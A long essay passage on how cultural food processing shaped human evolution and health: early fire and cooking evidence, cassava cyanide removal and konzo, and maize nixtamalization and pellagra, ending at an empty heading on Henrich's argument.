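Cooking requires fire, and archaeologists distinguish three levels of skill with it. People use fire if they carry a burning branch home from a wildfire and let it burn out. They control fire if they can keep it going and manage it in a hearth. They make fire if they can start it when they want to. Regular cooking needs at least a dependable supply of fire, and a group that can't make fire loses its supply when its last hearth goes out, until it finds another wildfire or a neighbour with a fire to share.

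The oldest strong evidence of fire use comes from Wonderwerk Cave in South Africa. In *New evidence for Early Pleistocene use of fire at Wonderwerk Cave*, Marin-Monfort, Shaw and colleagues (2026) tested small mammal bones that owls had dropped there in pellets. They used infrared spectroscopy and a new method that detects the red glow of burnt bone under blue light. Both methods identified all 32 white and grey bones from the lower layer as burnt. The bones lay about 30 metres from the ancient entrance, too deep for a wildfire to reach. The layer is between 1.79 and 1.07 million years old, and the researchers favour a date near the older end. They think early humans, most likely *Homo erectus*, brought natural fire into the cave and tended it until it burned out. The researchers found no evidence of cooking.

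Other African finds are harder to interpret. A wildfire could have burned the sediment at Koobi Fora, an open-air site in Kenya about 1.5 million years old. The burnt bones at Swartkrans in South Africa, which are 1.0 to 1.5 million years old, seem to have moved from where they first lay.

The earliest evidence of controlled fire comes from Gesher Benot Ya'aqov in Israel, where people returned to the same hearths about 780,000 years ago. It also provides the earliest direct evidence of cooking, presented in *Evidence for the cooking of fish 780,000 years ago* (Zohar et al., 2022). The site held more than 40,000 fish remains. Most of the fish's throat teeth lay near clusters of burnt flint that mark the hearths, and X-ray analysis indicated that the teeth had been heated to less than 500 °C. Such moderate heat suggests cooking rather than a rubbish fire, although people could have eaten the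 fish raw and dropped the remains near the flames.

In December 2025, Rob Davis, Nick Ashton and colleagues reported evidence of fire-making 400,000 years ago from their excavations at Barnham in eastern England, much older than any previously known. Science News' *Neandertals mastered fire-making tools 400,000 years ago* describes clay there that fires had heated repeatedly to more than 700 °C. Near it were heat-shattered flint and small pieces of iron pyrite, a mineral that throws sparks when struck against flint. Pyrite is extremely rare in the area, so somebody probably carried it to the site. The fire-makers were probably early Neanderthals or a closely related group.

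The previous record was about 50,000 years old and rested on wear marks on Neanderthal tools from France. *Use it or lose it* (2025) criticises that evidence because the tools carried no traces of pyrite and the researchers had not run their comparison experiments blind. The evidence from Barnham is stronger and persuaded even Dennis Sandgathe, an archaeologist who had argued that European Neanderthals depended on wildfires.

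One site doesn't show that everybody could make fire. The archaeologist Marie Soressi told Science News that people may have invented the technique and then lost it because populations were so sparse. In Science Media Centre Spain's *Evidence found that humans made fire 400,000 years ago* (2025), Andreu Ollé lists several other European sites with fire from about the same time, but notes that Atapuerca in Spain has none, even though archaeologists have studied it thoroughly.

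### Small teeth before regular fire

The main objection to Wrangham's hypothesis is that the body changed long before the earliest evidence of regular cooking. *Homo erectus* had small molars about 1.9 million years ago, but the first direct evidence of cooking is more than a million years younger, and signs of fire become reasonably common only from about 400,000 years ago. Evidence from Wonderwerk Cave has narrowed the gap for the use of fire. But natural selection would have shrunk teeth across a whole species only if most of its members ate soft food daily, and an occasional fire in one cave does not show that they did.

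Carmody and Wrangham reply that traces of fire usually disappear quickly. They also argue that cooking would have soon followed control of fire, since captive apes offered raw and cooked food either preferred it cooked or had no preference. Both points are sensible, but poor preservation only explains why evidence of early cooking might be missing, and we would also expect to find no evidence if nobody had cooked. *A bioenergetic approach favors the preservation and protection of prey, not cooking* proposes other reasons early humans may have wanted fire, such as drying meat and keeping scavengers away from a carcass.

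A better explanation for the teeth is that people were already softening food with stone. For *Impact of meat and Lower Palaeolithic food processing techniques on chewing in humans* (2016), Zink and Lieberman had volunteers chew goat meat, carrots, beets and yams, some of it raw and some sliced, pounded or cooked. Sensors on the jaw measured effort. The volunteers spat out each mouthful when they would normally have swallowed it, and Zink photographed the pieces and measured their size. Raw goat barely broke up. Lieberman told the Harvard Gazette, in *Big gains in better chewing* (2016), that it was like chewing gum.

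From these measurements, Zink and Lieberman calculated that a diet of one-third meat would have saved nearly two million chews a year, or 13%, and reduced total chewing force by 15%. Slicing the meat and pounding the roots would have saved another 5% of chews and 12% of force. Volunteers also chewed sliced meat into much smaller pieces. Cooking helped too, though The New York Times (2016) reported that cooked meat took more chewing before it broke into finer particles. Early humans were cutting meat with stone tools by about 2.6 million years ago, so this explanation fits the dates without requiring fire.

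*Bite force production and the origin of Homo* (2025) concludes from fossil evidence that *Homo habilis* was already poorly suited to forceful chewing with its molars, which suggests that selection for powerful jaws had weakened before *Homo erectus* appeared. Cooking may have made teeth smaller still, but it probably didn't start the reduction.

The case for cooking is stronger for the later stages of human evolution. Carmody, Dannemann and colleagues (2016), in *Genetic Evidence of Human Adaptation to a Cooked Diet*, fed 24 mice raw or cooked beef or sweet potato for five days and recorded which liver genes changed in activity. They then looked for the genes whose activity also differs between humans and other primates. More of these genes showed signs of selection in the human lineage than chance would predict, and the changes arose before modern humans split from Neanderthals and their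 relatives the Denisovans, at least 275,000 years ago. The evidence is indirect, since a gene that responds to cooked food may have changed for another reason. But the date fits the archaeology, and a quarter of a million years is ample time for bodies to adapt.

The evidence therefore supports Wrangham's central idea more strongly than his timetable. Food preparation probably shaped human teeth, starting with stone tools and meat. Cooking then provided more energy than pounding alone, at least from starchy plants. It is still unclear whether cooking also drove the early growth of the brain, and chewing experiments can't settle that because they measure only what happens in the mouth.

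### A need that genes cannot supply

Food preparation is a form of counteractive niche construction because it softens tough food before people chew it. This weakens selection for large molars and strong jaws, which then shrink over many generations. *The co-evolution of hominins and Stone Age culture* (2026) suggests that smaller teeth could have made early humans dependent on preparing their food. Cooking could have had the same effect on the gut.

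Children inherit small teeth and a short gut through their genes, but they have to learn how to tend a fire and which foods to cook on it. *Burn Selection* (2026) reports that all preindustrial human cultures could make fire or at least maintain it. The human body therefore relies on an environment that exists only because each generation teaches the next to rebuild it. People are well adapted to eating roots and meat when they can cook them, but they have a serious adaptive lag in the older environment without fire. The raw wild diet of a distant ancestor would be an evolutionary mismatch for a modern human.

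This dependence would be very dangerous if people often forgot how to cook, but they rarely do. Everyone in a group eats at least several times a week, children watch the cooking from infancy, and anyone who skips it finds raw tubers unpleasant. A group could still lose the skill of making fire, as Soressi thinks may have happened in Neanderthal times. This loss would have done more harm to later people, whose bodies had come to rely on cooked food, than to earlier ones.

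## Cassava and the removal of cyanide

Cooking makes most roots softer and safer, but it does not make bitter cassava safe. Cassava, also called manioc, is a tropical shrub whose starchy roots contain enough cyanide to kill a person who eats them without proper preparation. It is also one of the world's main staples. *Tropical Plantains, Tubers, and Roots* (Lawrence, Hitlamani and colleagues, 2026) puts the 2023 harvest at 335 million tonnes, nearly two-thirds of it from Africa. People in Amazonia worked out how to remove the cyanide long ago, but cassava still cripples people in parts of Africa where it has been grown for generations.

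### A poison in two parts

Cassava contains linamarin, a compound that holds cyanide in a chemically bound form, and almost no free cyanide. The plant stores linamarin in fluid-filled compartments inside its cells, while linamarase, the enzyme that breaks it down, is in the cell walls. When a knife, a grater or a tooth breaks the cells, the two mix. Linamarase splits linamarin into glucose and acetone cyanohydrin, which then breaks down into acetone and hydrogen cyanide (Schrenk, Bignami and colleagues, 2019, *Evaluation of the health risks related to the presence of cyanogenic glycosides*). One gram of linamarin yields 109 milligrams of hydrogen cyanide.

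Cyanide stops cells from using oxygen to produce energy, which harms the brain and heart first. Schrenk and colleagues give a lethal dose of 0.5 to 3.5 milligrams per kilogram of body weight, or 30 to 210 milligrams for a 60-kilogram adult. A very bitter root can release 500 milligrams of cyanide per kilogram, so as little as 60 grams could kill an adult of that weight.

The amount of cyanide that cassava can release ranges from under 10 to over 500 milligrams per kilogram of fresh root, according to *Chemical ecology in coupled human and natural systems*, a review by McKey, Cavagnaro and colleagues (2010) of how people and cassava have shaped each other. Roots below 100 milligrams count as sweet and those above as bitter, although there is no natural break between them. Some bitter roots in the Democratic Republic of the Congo exceed 1,000. The international safety limit for cassava flour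 is 10 milligrams per kilogram.

The body can dispose of small amounts of cyanide by converting it to thiocyanate, which leaves in the urine. The conversion requires sulphur, which comes from the amino acids methionine and cysteine. Fish is rich in both, but cassava contains very little of either, so the same cassava flour is more dangerous to someone who eats almost nothing else than to someone who also eats fish.

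### Why boiling whole roots fails

Boiling a whole root destroys the linamarase before it can reach the linamarin, so much of the linamarin survives. Gut bacteria with similar enzymes can then release the cyanide after the meal.

*Cyanide Content of Cassava Food Products Available in Australia* (Quinn, Myrans and Gleadow, 2022) compares how much cyanide boiling removes from whole and grated cassava. The researchers bought frozen cassava in Melbourne and simmered it for 20 minutes, as the packets instructed. Cyanide in whole pieces of root fell from 19.8 to 11.7 milligrams per kilogram, still above the limit for flour. In grated cassava it fell from 12.9 to 1.3. Grating had already mixed the enzyme with the linamarin, and small pieces also lose more cyanide to the water. These were mild roots sold for home cooking. If boiling removed the same share from a whole bitter root that started at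 400 milligrams per kilogram, it would leave about 240.

### The Tukanoan method

The Tukanoans of the north-west Amazon grow mostly bitter cassava and eat it as their staple. They peel the roots and grate them to a wet pulp, then wash and squeeze the pulp to separate the fibre from a milky liquid. The starch settles to the bottom of the liquid, which they pour off and boil into a drink. They leave the starch and fibre to stand for about two days before baking them into flatbread.

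The method depends on the order of its steps. Grating breaks the cells and starts the reaction, washing removes much of the poison, and standing gives the enzyme time to break down more of the remaining linamarin. Heat comes last, when it can drive off the hydrogen cyanide instead of leaving the cyanide bound in linamarin. The Conversation describes similar grating, rinsing and cooking elsewhere in Amazonia, where people once grated cassava on boards studded with fish teeth or chips of rock and now mostly use rough sheets of tin.

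The anthropologist Darna Dufour measured how well such methods work in north-west Amazonia and, according to McKey and colleagues, found that they typically remove 97 to 99% of the cyanide. If a root contains 500 milligrams of cyanide per kilogram, 97% removal leaves 15 milligrams for each kilogram of root, three times the 5 milligrams left by 99% removal.

In *Total cyanide quantification in processing stages of cassava flour*, a study of Brazilian flour-making, the roots began with 160 milligrams of cyanide per kilogram and still had 149 after grinding. Pressing out the juice cut this to 68, and roasting cut it to 5. Grinding is essential but removes little cyanide by itself, so a cook who ground the roots and skipped the pressing would lose much of the benefit.

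### Why farmers grow the bitter kind

A Tukanoan woman spends several hours a day processing bitter cassava, whereas sweet cassava needs only boiling. Tukanoans have sweet varieties but still prefer bitter ones, partly because they yield more. In *Why "Bitter" Cassava?*, Wilson and Dufour (2002) compared the two kinds in ten Tukanoan gardens and a control garden, and the bitter plants produced more in both settings. They think this is most likely because bitter plants resist insects or disease better.

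Experiments support the idea that cyanide protects cassava from some pests. High cyanide levels stop a root-feeding bug, *Cyrtomenus bergi*, from developing, which also keeps out the microbes that enter through the wounds it makes. But they do nothing against the cassava mealybug, which sucks sap without breaking many cells. McKey and colleagues write that farmers often care more about cassava's taste and texture than about yield or pests.

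In interviews, African women who grow bitter cassava gave other reasons for growing it. Rodents leave it alone, and so do thieves, who would have to process the roots before eating them. Because the flour takes work to make, the women are less obliged to share it with neighbours. They saw neither the poison nor the processing as a problem. Bitter varieties also tolerate drought better, and farmers can leave the roots in the ground until they need them.

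Processing has probably changed the plant as well. People who simply boil their roots have a strong reason to avoid toxic varieties. Where people grate and wash the roots, toxicity does them little harm, so toxic varieties, which resist pests better, can spread. McKey and colleagues use this to explain why both sweet (less toxic) and bitter (more toxic) varieties exist. They also discuss a hypothesis that sweet cassava came first and that people began grating it to make flour that would keep, since the roots spoil soon after harvest. Bitter varieties could then have evolved later because the flour-makers were already removing the poison. When the review appeared, geneticists had not established which kind came first.

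### Cassava in Africa

Traders brought cassava to Africa from the sixteenth century onwards. *Domestication and Diversity in Manioc* (Rival and McKey, 2008) notes that it often replaced yams in West Africa. Amazonian farmers had had at least 8,000 years to learn how to handle cassava, and McKey and colleagues think much of this knowledge did not cross the Atlantic with the plant. Early African growers probably suffered many poisonings.

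African farmers later developed their own methods, many as effective as the Amazonian ones. In West Africa, people grate and ferment the roots, press out the liquid and toast the result into dry granules called gari. In Central Africa, people commonly soak the roots until microbes soften them, then dry and pound them into flour. On Idjwi, an island in Lake Kivu in the eastern Congo, families dry the roots in the sun for four days, leave them to ferment in heaps for three and dry them for another three. In wet weather, the process can take two weeks.

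Hunger, trade and war have all led people to shorten the ten-day process. During a drought in Mozambique in 1981, hungry families cut the time they spent drying their cassava. In what was then Zaire, a new road to the capital made cassava the main cash crop, and producers shortened the processing to get it to market sooner. War has had the same effect in the eastern Congo. Drought also kills other crops, which leaves people more dependent on bitter cassava, and it raises the cyanide content of the roots. Market flour in northern Mozambique averaged 40 milligrams of cyanide per kilogram in a normal year and 100 to 200 in a drought year.

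### Konzo

The worst common result is konzo, a permanent paralysis of the legs that comes on in less than a week and doesn't get worse afterwards. It usually affects children and women of childbearing age. People with mild konzo walk stiffly without help, others need one or two sticks, and the worst affected can't walk at all. In affected areas it usually disables 1 to 5% of people, and up to 20% in some parts of the western Congo. Researchers connected it to cassava only when they investigated the Mozambican epidemic of 1981.

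That epidemic largely spared the coast, where people ate fish. Baguma, Malembaka and colleagues (2021) tested the role of diet more directly in *Revisiting Konzo Risk Factors in Three Areas Differently Affected by Spastic Paraparesis*. They compared 11 young konzo patients from Burhinyi, a rural area of the eastern Congo, with healthy pupils from Burhinyi, Idjwi and the city of Bukavu. They used high thiocyanate in the urine as the sign of cyanide poisoning.

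| Group | Number | Cyanide poisoning | Malnutrition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Konzo patients, Burhinyi | 11 | 81.8% | 81.8% |
| Healthy pupils, Burhinyi | 30 | 50.0% | 30.0% |
| Healthy pupils, Idjwi | 46 | 63.0% | 26.1% |
| Healthy pupils, Bukavu | 58 | 27.6% | 17.2% |

On the island of Idjwi, nearly two-thirds of pupils had cyanide poisoning, yet nobody had reported konzo there. The island has fish and fertile soil, and the recent wars largely did not reach it. Baguma and colleagues conclude that malnutrition may determine which of the people exposed to cyanide develop konzo.

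There were only eleven patients, and doctors had examined them about ten years before the researchers recruited the healthy pupils. Konzo may also have made the patients thinner, since a child who can't walk may find it harder to get food. But the biology also suggests that poor nutrition contributes to konzo, because people who eat too little protein lack the sulphur they need to dispose of cyanide.

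Diet may also explain why nobody has observed konzo in South America. Amazonian processing is very effective, but so are many African methods, and finished cassava foods on both continents contain some cyanide. Amazonians who live along rivers eat a lot of fish, which may protect them from konzo. McKey and colleagues warn that mercury pollution could lead them to eat less fish, which would weaken this protection even if they processed their cassava just as carefully.

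### Harm to children without konzo

A World Health Organization study of six African countries estimated that 1,066 people develop konzo and 227 die from it each year, with 18,203 years of healthy life lost. It relied on reported cases, so the true figures are probably higher. In *Children's cognitive impairment associated with cassava cyanide*, Chen and Wu (2024) argue that the larger burden falls on children who never develop konzo.

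Chen and Wu start from a study of Congolese households in which each additional milligram of cyanide per kilogram of flour was associated with a loss of 0.19 points on a test of young children's cognitive ability, scored like an IQ test. They estimate that Congolese flour contains a median of 12.5 milligrams per kilogram, which implies a loss of 2.37 points. A loss that seems small for one child pushes more children below 70, the threshold for intellectual disability, when it lowers scores across the whole population. Chen and Wu calculate 1,643 extra cases per 100,000 children, nearly all mild, and a total loss of 3.01 million years of healthy life among Congolese children under five.

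That total covers the whole lives of five years' worth of children, so it isn't directly comparable with the annual figure for konzo. Dividing it by five gives about 600,000 years of healthy life for each year's children, still more than thirty times the burden of konzo.

The estimate is very uncertain, and Chen and Wu's ranges extend down to zero. The link between flour and test scores comes from one observational study, which adjusted for household circumstances but can't rule out other effects of poverty. The flour samples came largely from villages in programmes to reduce cyanide, and some from the homes of konzo patients. Flour products from markets in Kinshasa, the capital, averaged only 1.5 to 2.9 milligrams per kilogram. Applying the village levels to every child in the country probably exaggerates the harm, but the actual harm could still be much larger than the harm from konzo.

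### The wetting method

Families can use the wetting method to remove much of the cyanide left in finished flour. They mix the flour with water, spread it in a thin layer and leave it for a few hours before cooking. The water allows linamarase still in the flour to break down the remaining linamarin, and the hydrogen cyanide escapes into the air. The method adds a step to the existing process but requires no new crop or machine.

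Chen and Wu collect the results from several Congolese programmes. In six villages in the Boko area, average cyanide fell from between 19 and 41 milligrams per kilogram to between 8 and 12. In three other Boko villages, it fell from 44, 74 and 43 in July 2011 to 15, 18 and 9 a year later. In Kay Kalenge village, the average was still only 9 when researchers returned in November 2012, more than a year after the programme ended.

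These figures compare the cyanide in each village's flour with earlier levels in the same village, and the weather also affects those levels. But flour from the three Boko villages had much less cyanide in one July than in the previous July, so the season can't explain their improvement. The method works, although two of those three villages still exceeded the safety limit after a year of instruction.

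### Why poisoning has lasted so long

The history of cassava supports Laland and Brown's claim that culture can repair a harm without a change in human genes. Amazonians thoroughly solved the problem of cassava's cyanide, and many African communities solved it within a few centuries. This history is much weaker evidence that such repairs are quick, since konzo continues more than 400 years after the crop reached Africa and has recently appeared in Zambia for the first time.

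Many African communities have had less than four centuries to learn how to remove cyanide from cassava. African production has more than tripled since 1980, partly because farmers on poor or dry land have switched to cassava from more demanding crops. Poisoning has historically been worst where cassava was new. Each community that adopts the crop has to work out the processing techniques or learn them from others, so poisoning can persist across the continent even as communities that have grown cassava for longer learn to prevent it.

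McKey and colleagues argue that farmers generally know how to make cassava safe, and that the main obstacle is a lack of choice. Behavior during the droughts supports this, because people who cut the drying time in a famine had presumably dried their cassava for longer before it. However, flour in northern Mozambique had four times the safe level of cyanide even in a normal year. The villages also reduced their cyanide exposure after learning the wetting method, a cheap technique, which suggests that a lack of knowledge was part of the problem. Poverty probably explains the epidemics better than it explains the steady exposure between them.

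Some of the harm is also as hard to trace to a food as diabetes is. Konzo comes on suddenly after a long period of poor diet, and most people who eat the same food don't get it. No parent could notice a child's loss of two points on a cognitive test.

Even so, growing bitter cassava may be a poor family's best choice. In a drought it can be the only crop left, and starvation would kill more people than konzo disables. If "adaptive" means helping people survive and reproduce, as Laland and Brown use the term, growing bitter cassava has probably been adaptive in many places where it also damages health.

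Buyers can't see cyanide, so a careful producer may earn no more than a careless one. *Cassava study Pre-analysis plan* (2025) describes a trial in 80 Nigerian villages that could help show whether producers leave cyanide in gari because they don't know how to remove it or because they lack an incentive to do so. Producers in some villages receive training in how to make low-cyanide gari. In others, they receive the same training and can also earn a higher price if their gari passes a test. The researchers plan to test a batch about eight days after the training, which can show whether people are able to make safer gari but not whether they will keep doing it.

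## Maize, alkali cooking and pellagra

People who eat little besides maize can develop pellagra, a disease caused by a lack of niacin (vitamin B3). It usually begins with a rash on skin exposed to the sun, followed by diarrhoea and dementia, and it can kill. Indigenous peoples in Mexico and Central America avoided the disease by cooking their maize with lime, an alkali. Europeans adopted the crop without the method, and pellagra later appeared in Europe, Africa and the American South.

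### Why maize alone is not enough

Cells use niacin to make NAD, a molecule they need to get energy from food. Maize contains niacin, but most of it is bound to hemicellulose, a plant fibre, in a form the body can't absorb. The body can also make NAD from the amino acid tryptophan, but maize protein contains little tryptophan and the conversion is inefficient. Cercillieux, Ciarlo and Canto (2022), in *Balancing NAD+ deficits with nicotinamide riboside*, report that rats needed about fifty times as much tryptophan as niacin to get a similar benefit.

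Other foods can make up the shortfall. Beans supply niacin and tryptophan, and milk and eggs supply tryptophan. Someone who ate plenty of beans every day would have had little risk of pellagra, however they cooked their maize. In much of South America, people grew maize but rarely treated it with lime. They drank much of it as beer and could also eat potatoes, quinoa, cassava and fish (Bradley 2019, *Innovative use of alkalis in the ancient Americas*).

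The cooking method therefore matters most when people have nothing but maize to eat. Frank (2022), in *Prevention and Control Strategies for Non-Communicable Disease*, recalls treating pellagra as a doctor in Tanzania in the late 1970s. It came back at the end of every dry season, when villagers had only stored maize left. A cheap injection of B vitamins cured patients within days, but they typically returned the following year with the same symptoms.

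### What alkali cooking does

Nixtamalization takes its name from a word in Nahuatl, the Aztec language. The lime is calcium hydroxide, made from burnt limestone or shells. *Processing of whole maize*, from the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO), describes the method in rural Mexico. The cook mixes one part maize with two parts of a roughly 1% lime solution, heats the mixture to 80 °C for 20 to 45 minutes and leaves it overnight. The next day she pours off the liquid, washes the kernels two or three times, grinds them into dough and bakes it as tortillas. Guatemalan cooks heat the maize to about 94 °C for 46 to 67 minutes. The whole process takes 14 to 15 hours, most of it cooking and soaking.

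During cooking and soaking, the alkali breaks down the hemicellulose in the hulls, which then come off in the wash. It also frees the bound niacin. The layer just under the hull, which is rich in protein and B vitamins, stays on the kernel. The maize still loses about 15% of its dry weight (range 9 to 21%).

Calcium from the lime binds to the starch, and tortillas can supply up to 67% of a person's daily calcium. The lime also makes the dough hold together. Europeans make flat maize cakes without lime, and *Traditional Foods From Maize (Zea mays L.) in Europe* (Revilla, Alves and colleagues, 2022) describes the paste as brittle and sandy.

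Lime destroys some of the tryptophan in maize protein, about 8% when cooks add 0.2% lime and more than 25% when they add 1%. But it also improves the balance between two other amino acids, leucine and isoleucine, and can make the protein easier to digest. Most researchers credit the freed niacin with preventing pellagra, whereas Frank credits lime with making tryptophan usable. The freed niacin is probably the main reason alkali cooking prevents pellagra, but it may not be the only one.

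Nixtamalization also removes or breaks down aflatoxins, mould poisons that can cause liver cancer. *Mycotoxins during the Processes of Nixtamalization and Tortilla Production* (Schaarschmidt and Fauhl-Hassek, 2019) reviews experiments in which the reduction ranged from about 40% in naturally mouldy maize to 95% in maize that researchers had infected. Arizona State University's *Ancient cooking technique offers modern defense against dangerous food toxin* (2026) reports that researchers who recreated the methods of Guatemalan households removed 81% of the most dangerous aflatoxin. Longer soaking removed more, but very hot cooking removed slightly less because the maize dried out before the lime had finished working.

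Some of the reported reductions in aflatoxin may be too high. Alkali opens a ring in the aflatoxin molecule, so common tests miss it, but acid can close the ring again. One team added acid to its samples before measuring them and found a reduction of only 52% in traditional tortillas. Nixtamalization also lowers the levels of fumonisins, another group of mould poisons, but it may leave altered forms that are still harmful.

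### Which societies used it

In *Traditional maize processing techniques in the new world*, Katz, Hediger and Valleroy (1974) compared indigenous societies across the Americas by their reliance on maize and whether they cooked it in alkali. Alkali cooking generally accompanied heavy reliance on maize. They argued that without alkali cooking, societies living mainly on maize would have suffered considerable malnutrition. South America was the main exception, with extensive maize farming but few traditions of alkali cooking.

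This correlation can't show which came first. People may have started using alkali because maize was making them ill, or alkali may have allowed them to eat more maize. Groups that relied on untreated maize may also have switched to other foods or died out before anyone could describe them. Neighbouring societies copy one another, so many cases of alkali cooking may go back to a few inventions. The correlation also doesn't show that people used alkali for their health, since anyone who grinds maize every day has good reason to want softer kernels without hulls.

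Archaeology could help establish the order of events, but the early evidence is indirect. Maize was a staple in Central America by about 4,000 years ago. The oldest signs of nixtamalization are grinding stones from the south coast of Guatemala, dating from 1500 to 1200 BCE, which archaeologists think people used on cooked maize. If both dates are right, people may have depended on maize for several centuries before they began to treat it with alkali. But Leachman (2020), in *Cooking and Culture*, notes that people could have used such stones for other kinds of food preparation.

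Johnson and Marston (2019), in *The experimental identification of nixtamalized maize through starch spherulites*, developed a more direct test. They soaked maize in lime water for 14 hours, cooked it at about 85 °C for seven hours, and repeated the process without lime for comparison. The lime produced starch spherulites, tiny balls of rearranged starch that can be recognised under a microscope. Archaeologists have since found spherulites in pits at San Bartolo, a Maya site in Guatemala. But the San Bartolo spherulites date from the later first millennium CE, about two thousand years after the grinding stones, and nobody yet knows when nixtamalization began.

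Early farmers may have relied on meat instead. Neff, Busquets-Vass and colleagues (2026), in *Nutritional adaptations to early maize cultivation*, analysed the bones of 39 people from Belize and concluded that people were eating maize-fed animals by 6,100 years ago. They reason that the bones contain more maize-derived lysine, another amino acid, than people could have got from eating maize directly. However, they assume lysine makes up only 0.15% of maize protein, while the figure in standard food tables is nearly 3%. This weakens their evidence that people ate maize-fed animals, though any meat would have helped to prevent pellagra.

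Alkali cooking eventually spread far north. Betzenhauser and Evans (2025), in *Unsung Heroes of Cahokian Cuisine*, find signs of it in limestone and crude pottery from Illinois, dating from about 900 to 1100 CE. People in eastern North America commonly used wood-ash lye instead of lime and ate the kernels as hominy, in stews and porridge. Briggs (2017), in *The Civil Cooking Pot*, links hominy to the standard cooking jar at Moundville in Alabama. The American South therefore had its own tradition of alkali cooking long before its pellagra epidemic.

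### Maize without lime

Farmers in Seville were growing maize by 1498, according to *Maize as a Food*. Most Europeans preferred wheat, so maize spread mainly where wheat grew badly. It became popular on the coast of north-western Spain after 1630. Bakers there made it into bread as they did other grains, often adding wheat or rye flour to hold the dough together. Northern Italians boiled maize meal into polenta. These methods made maize pleasant to eat but did not free its niacin.

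In 1735, the Spanish doctor Gaspar Casal described a disease that caused red rashes among poor peasants in Oviedo. Francesco Frapolli named it pellagra, from the Italian for "sour skin", in 1771. The French doctor and politician Théophile Roussel later promoted laws to replace maize with other cereals and increase livestock farming, and pellagra declined in France. The policy worked because people who ate less maize and more of other foods got more niacin, although the leading theory at the time was that maize contained a poison.

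Spanish and Portuguese traders took maize to Africa, where it gradually replaced more nutritious grains such as finger millet because it yielded more calories per acre. Frank points out that the sailors and merchants who carried it did little cooking and did not bring the practice of cooking maize with lime. Much the same happened with cassava.

### The epidemic in the American South

Doctors began reporting large outbreaks of pellagra in the American South in 1906. *Epidemiologists Explain Pellagra* (Marks, 2003) puts the death toll between 1900 and 1940 at 100,000 or more. Half the dead were African American and more than two-thirds were women. *Epidemic Economy* estimates that nearly three million people had the disease between 1906 and 1941. *The Rise and Fall of Pellagra in the American South* (Clay, Schmick and Troesken, 2017) reports about 230,000 cases and more than 7,000 deaths in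 1928, the peak year.

Most doctors thought pellagra was an infection because it was common in crowded asylums, prisons and orphanages. In 1914 the Surgeon General asked Joseph Goldberger, a doctor in the Public Health Service, to take over the investigation. Goldberger noticed that the staff of these institutions did not get pellagra. The inmates lived mainly on cornmeal, biscuits and molasses, sometimes with fatty salt pork, and rarely got fresh food.

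Goldberger arranged better food for two orphanages and part of an asylum. By the following spring, when pellagra usually peaked, the existing patients had recovered and nobody else had become ill. He then ran out of money, and pellagra came back, affecting 40% of the children at one orphanage. This is strong evidence that pellagra came from diet, because an infection would be unlikely to disappear and return with changes in the food.

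Influential Southerners nevertheless resisted the idea that cotton industry workers were badly fed. Their one good objection was that poor Southerners had eaten much the same diet for generations without an epidemic. Frank answers that the cornmeal had changed. The Beall degerminator, a milling machine patented in 1900 and 1901, removed the oily germ of the kernel so that cornmeal would keep longer. In six South Carolina mill towns, nearly 60% of residents ate shipped-in cornmeal every day, and only 12% ate local cornmeal that often.

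The machine is a plausible cause, but the loss of niacin may not fully explain its effect, since much of the niacin in ordinary cornmeal was unusable. Milling also removed the protein in the germ, including some of the scarce tryptophan. For people already close to deficiency, losing both could have been enough to cause disease. It is hard to tell how suddenly pellagra increased, because Southern states did not join the national system for recording deaths until the mid-1910s.

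### Cotton, niacin and enriched flour

Cotton also contributed to the epidemic by displacing food crops. Clay and colleagues tested this using the boll weevil, a cotton-destroying beetle that spread through the Carolinas between 1917 and 1922. They compared 141 counties from 1915 to 1925. After the weevil arrived, pellagra deaths fell 23 to 31% more in the counties that had grown the most cotton than in other infested counties. Farmers there planted more maize, peanuts and sweet potatoes. Death rates from typhoid, tuberculosis, measles and pneumonia did not fall significantly, so a general improvement in health is an unlikely explanation.

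The weevil also reduced farmers' incomes, so greater wealth can't explain the improvement. Poverty still made people vulnerable, because tenant farmers had little cash for milk or meat and mill workers often had to buy food on credit from the company store. But extra cotton income did little to prevent pellagra if cotton displaced local food. The disease increased again when cotton recovered in the 1920s, then fell when the Depression reduced cotton planting.

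In 1937, the biochemist Conrad Elvehjem and his colleagues identified niacin as the missing nutrient. They concentrated 400 grams of liver into 2.5 grams of powder that cured black tongue, the canine equivalent of pellagra. Working with larger amounts, they found that the active substances were two forms of niacin. Within a year, other researchers showed that niacin cured pellagra in people.

Some bakers began adding high-vitamin yeast to bread in 1938, but this probably did little for poor Southerners, who bought little bread. Between 1942 and 1949, 28 states passed laws requiring manufacturers to enrich staple foods. South Carolina's law covered bread and flour in 1942 and cornmeal and grits in 1943, and North Carolina covered all four in 1945. Pellagra had largely disappeared from the country by the 1950s.

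Deaths had already dropped sharply between the discovery of niacin and the first of these laws, so compulsory enrichment can't explain the whole decline. Clay and colleagues conclude that better medical knowledge and the laws both reduced deaths. Diets were also improving in the 1940s, which makes each factor's contribution hard to measure.

### How quickly people corrected the harm

Cultural change ended the American epidemic without genetic change, as Laland and Brown would expect. But it took about four decades, and more than two centuries passed between Casal's description of pellagra and the discovery of niacin. By then, Central Americans had probably been using a good remedy, lime-treated maize, for some three thousand years. The Spanish missionary Bernardino de Sahagún had described it in the sixteenth century.

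Europeans had little reason to think that lime prevented disease. Communities that always used it rarely saw pellagra, so they could recommend lime for better tortillas without knowing its other effects. Pellagra also takes about six months to develop in healthy people on a poor diet, which makes the cause hard to recognise. A trader could carry maize seed across an ocean without knowing how to cook it, but a new community had to learn nixtamalization from someone.

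Poverty as well as ignorance made pellagra hard to prevent. Goldberger had shown by 1915 that better food prevented the disease, but deaths didn't peak until 1928. His remedy required milk, meat or other foods that many families couldn't afford. Enriching cornmeal with niacin was easier because families could keep eating the same food without knowing anything about the vitamin.

But enrichment does not reach people who grind their own maize. This remains a problem in South Africa, where maize is a staple and most people eat it as a porridge called pap. Colbert, Bothma and colleagues (2024), in *Developing an Acceptable Nixtamalised Maize Product for South African Consumers*, tested nuggets, burgers and crisps made from lime-treated maize. After tasting them, 61% of participants said they would buy and prepare such foods. The participants were university students and staff, however, and the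 rural families with most to gain may have different tastes and less time to cook.

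## Whether traditions work without being understood

Central American cooks freed the niacin in maize long before anybody knew what niacin was. Their method was causally opaque, meaning that its users could not see why its steps worked. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich argues that many valuable traditions are like this and that people often do well to copy them without knowing the reasons. If Henrich is right, a population can repair a harm that none of its members understands, which would strengthen Laland and Brown's case.

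### Henrich's argument

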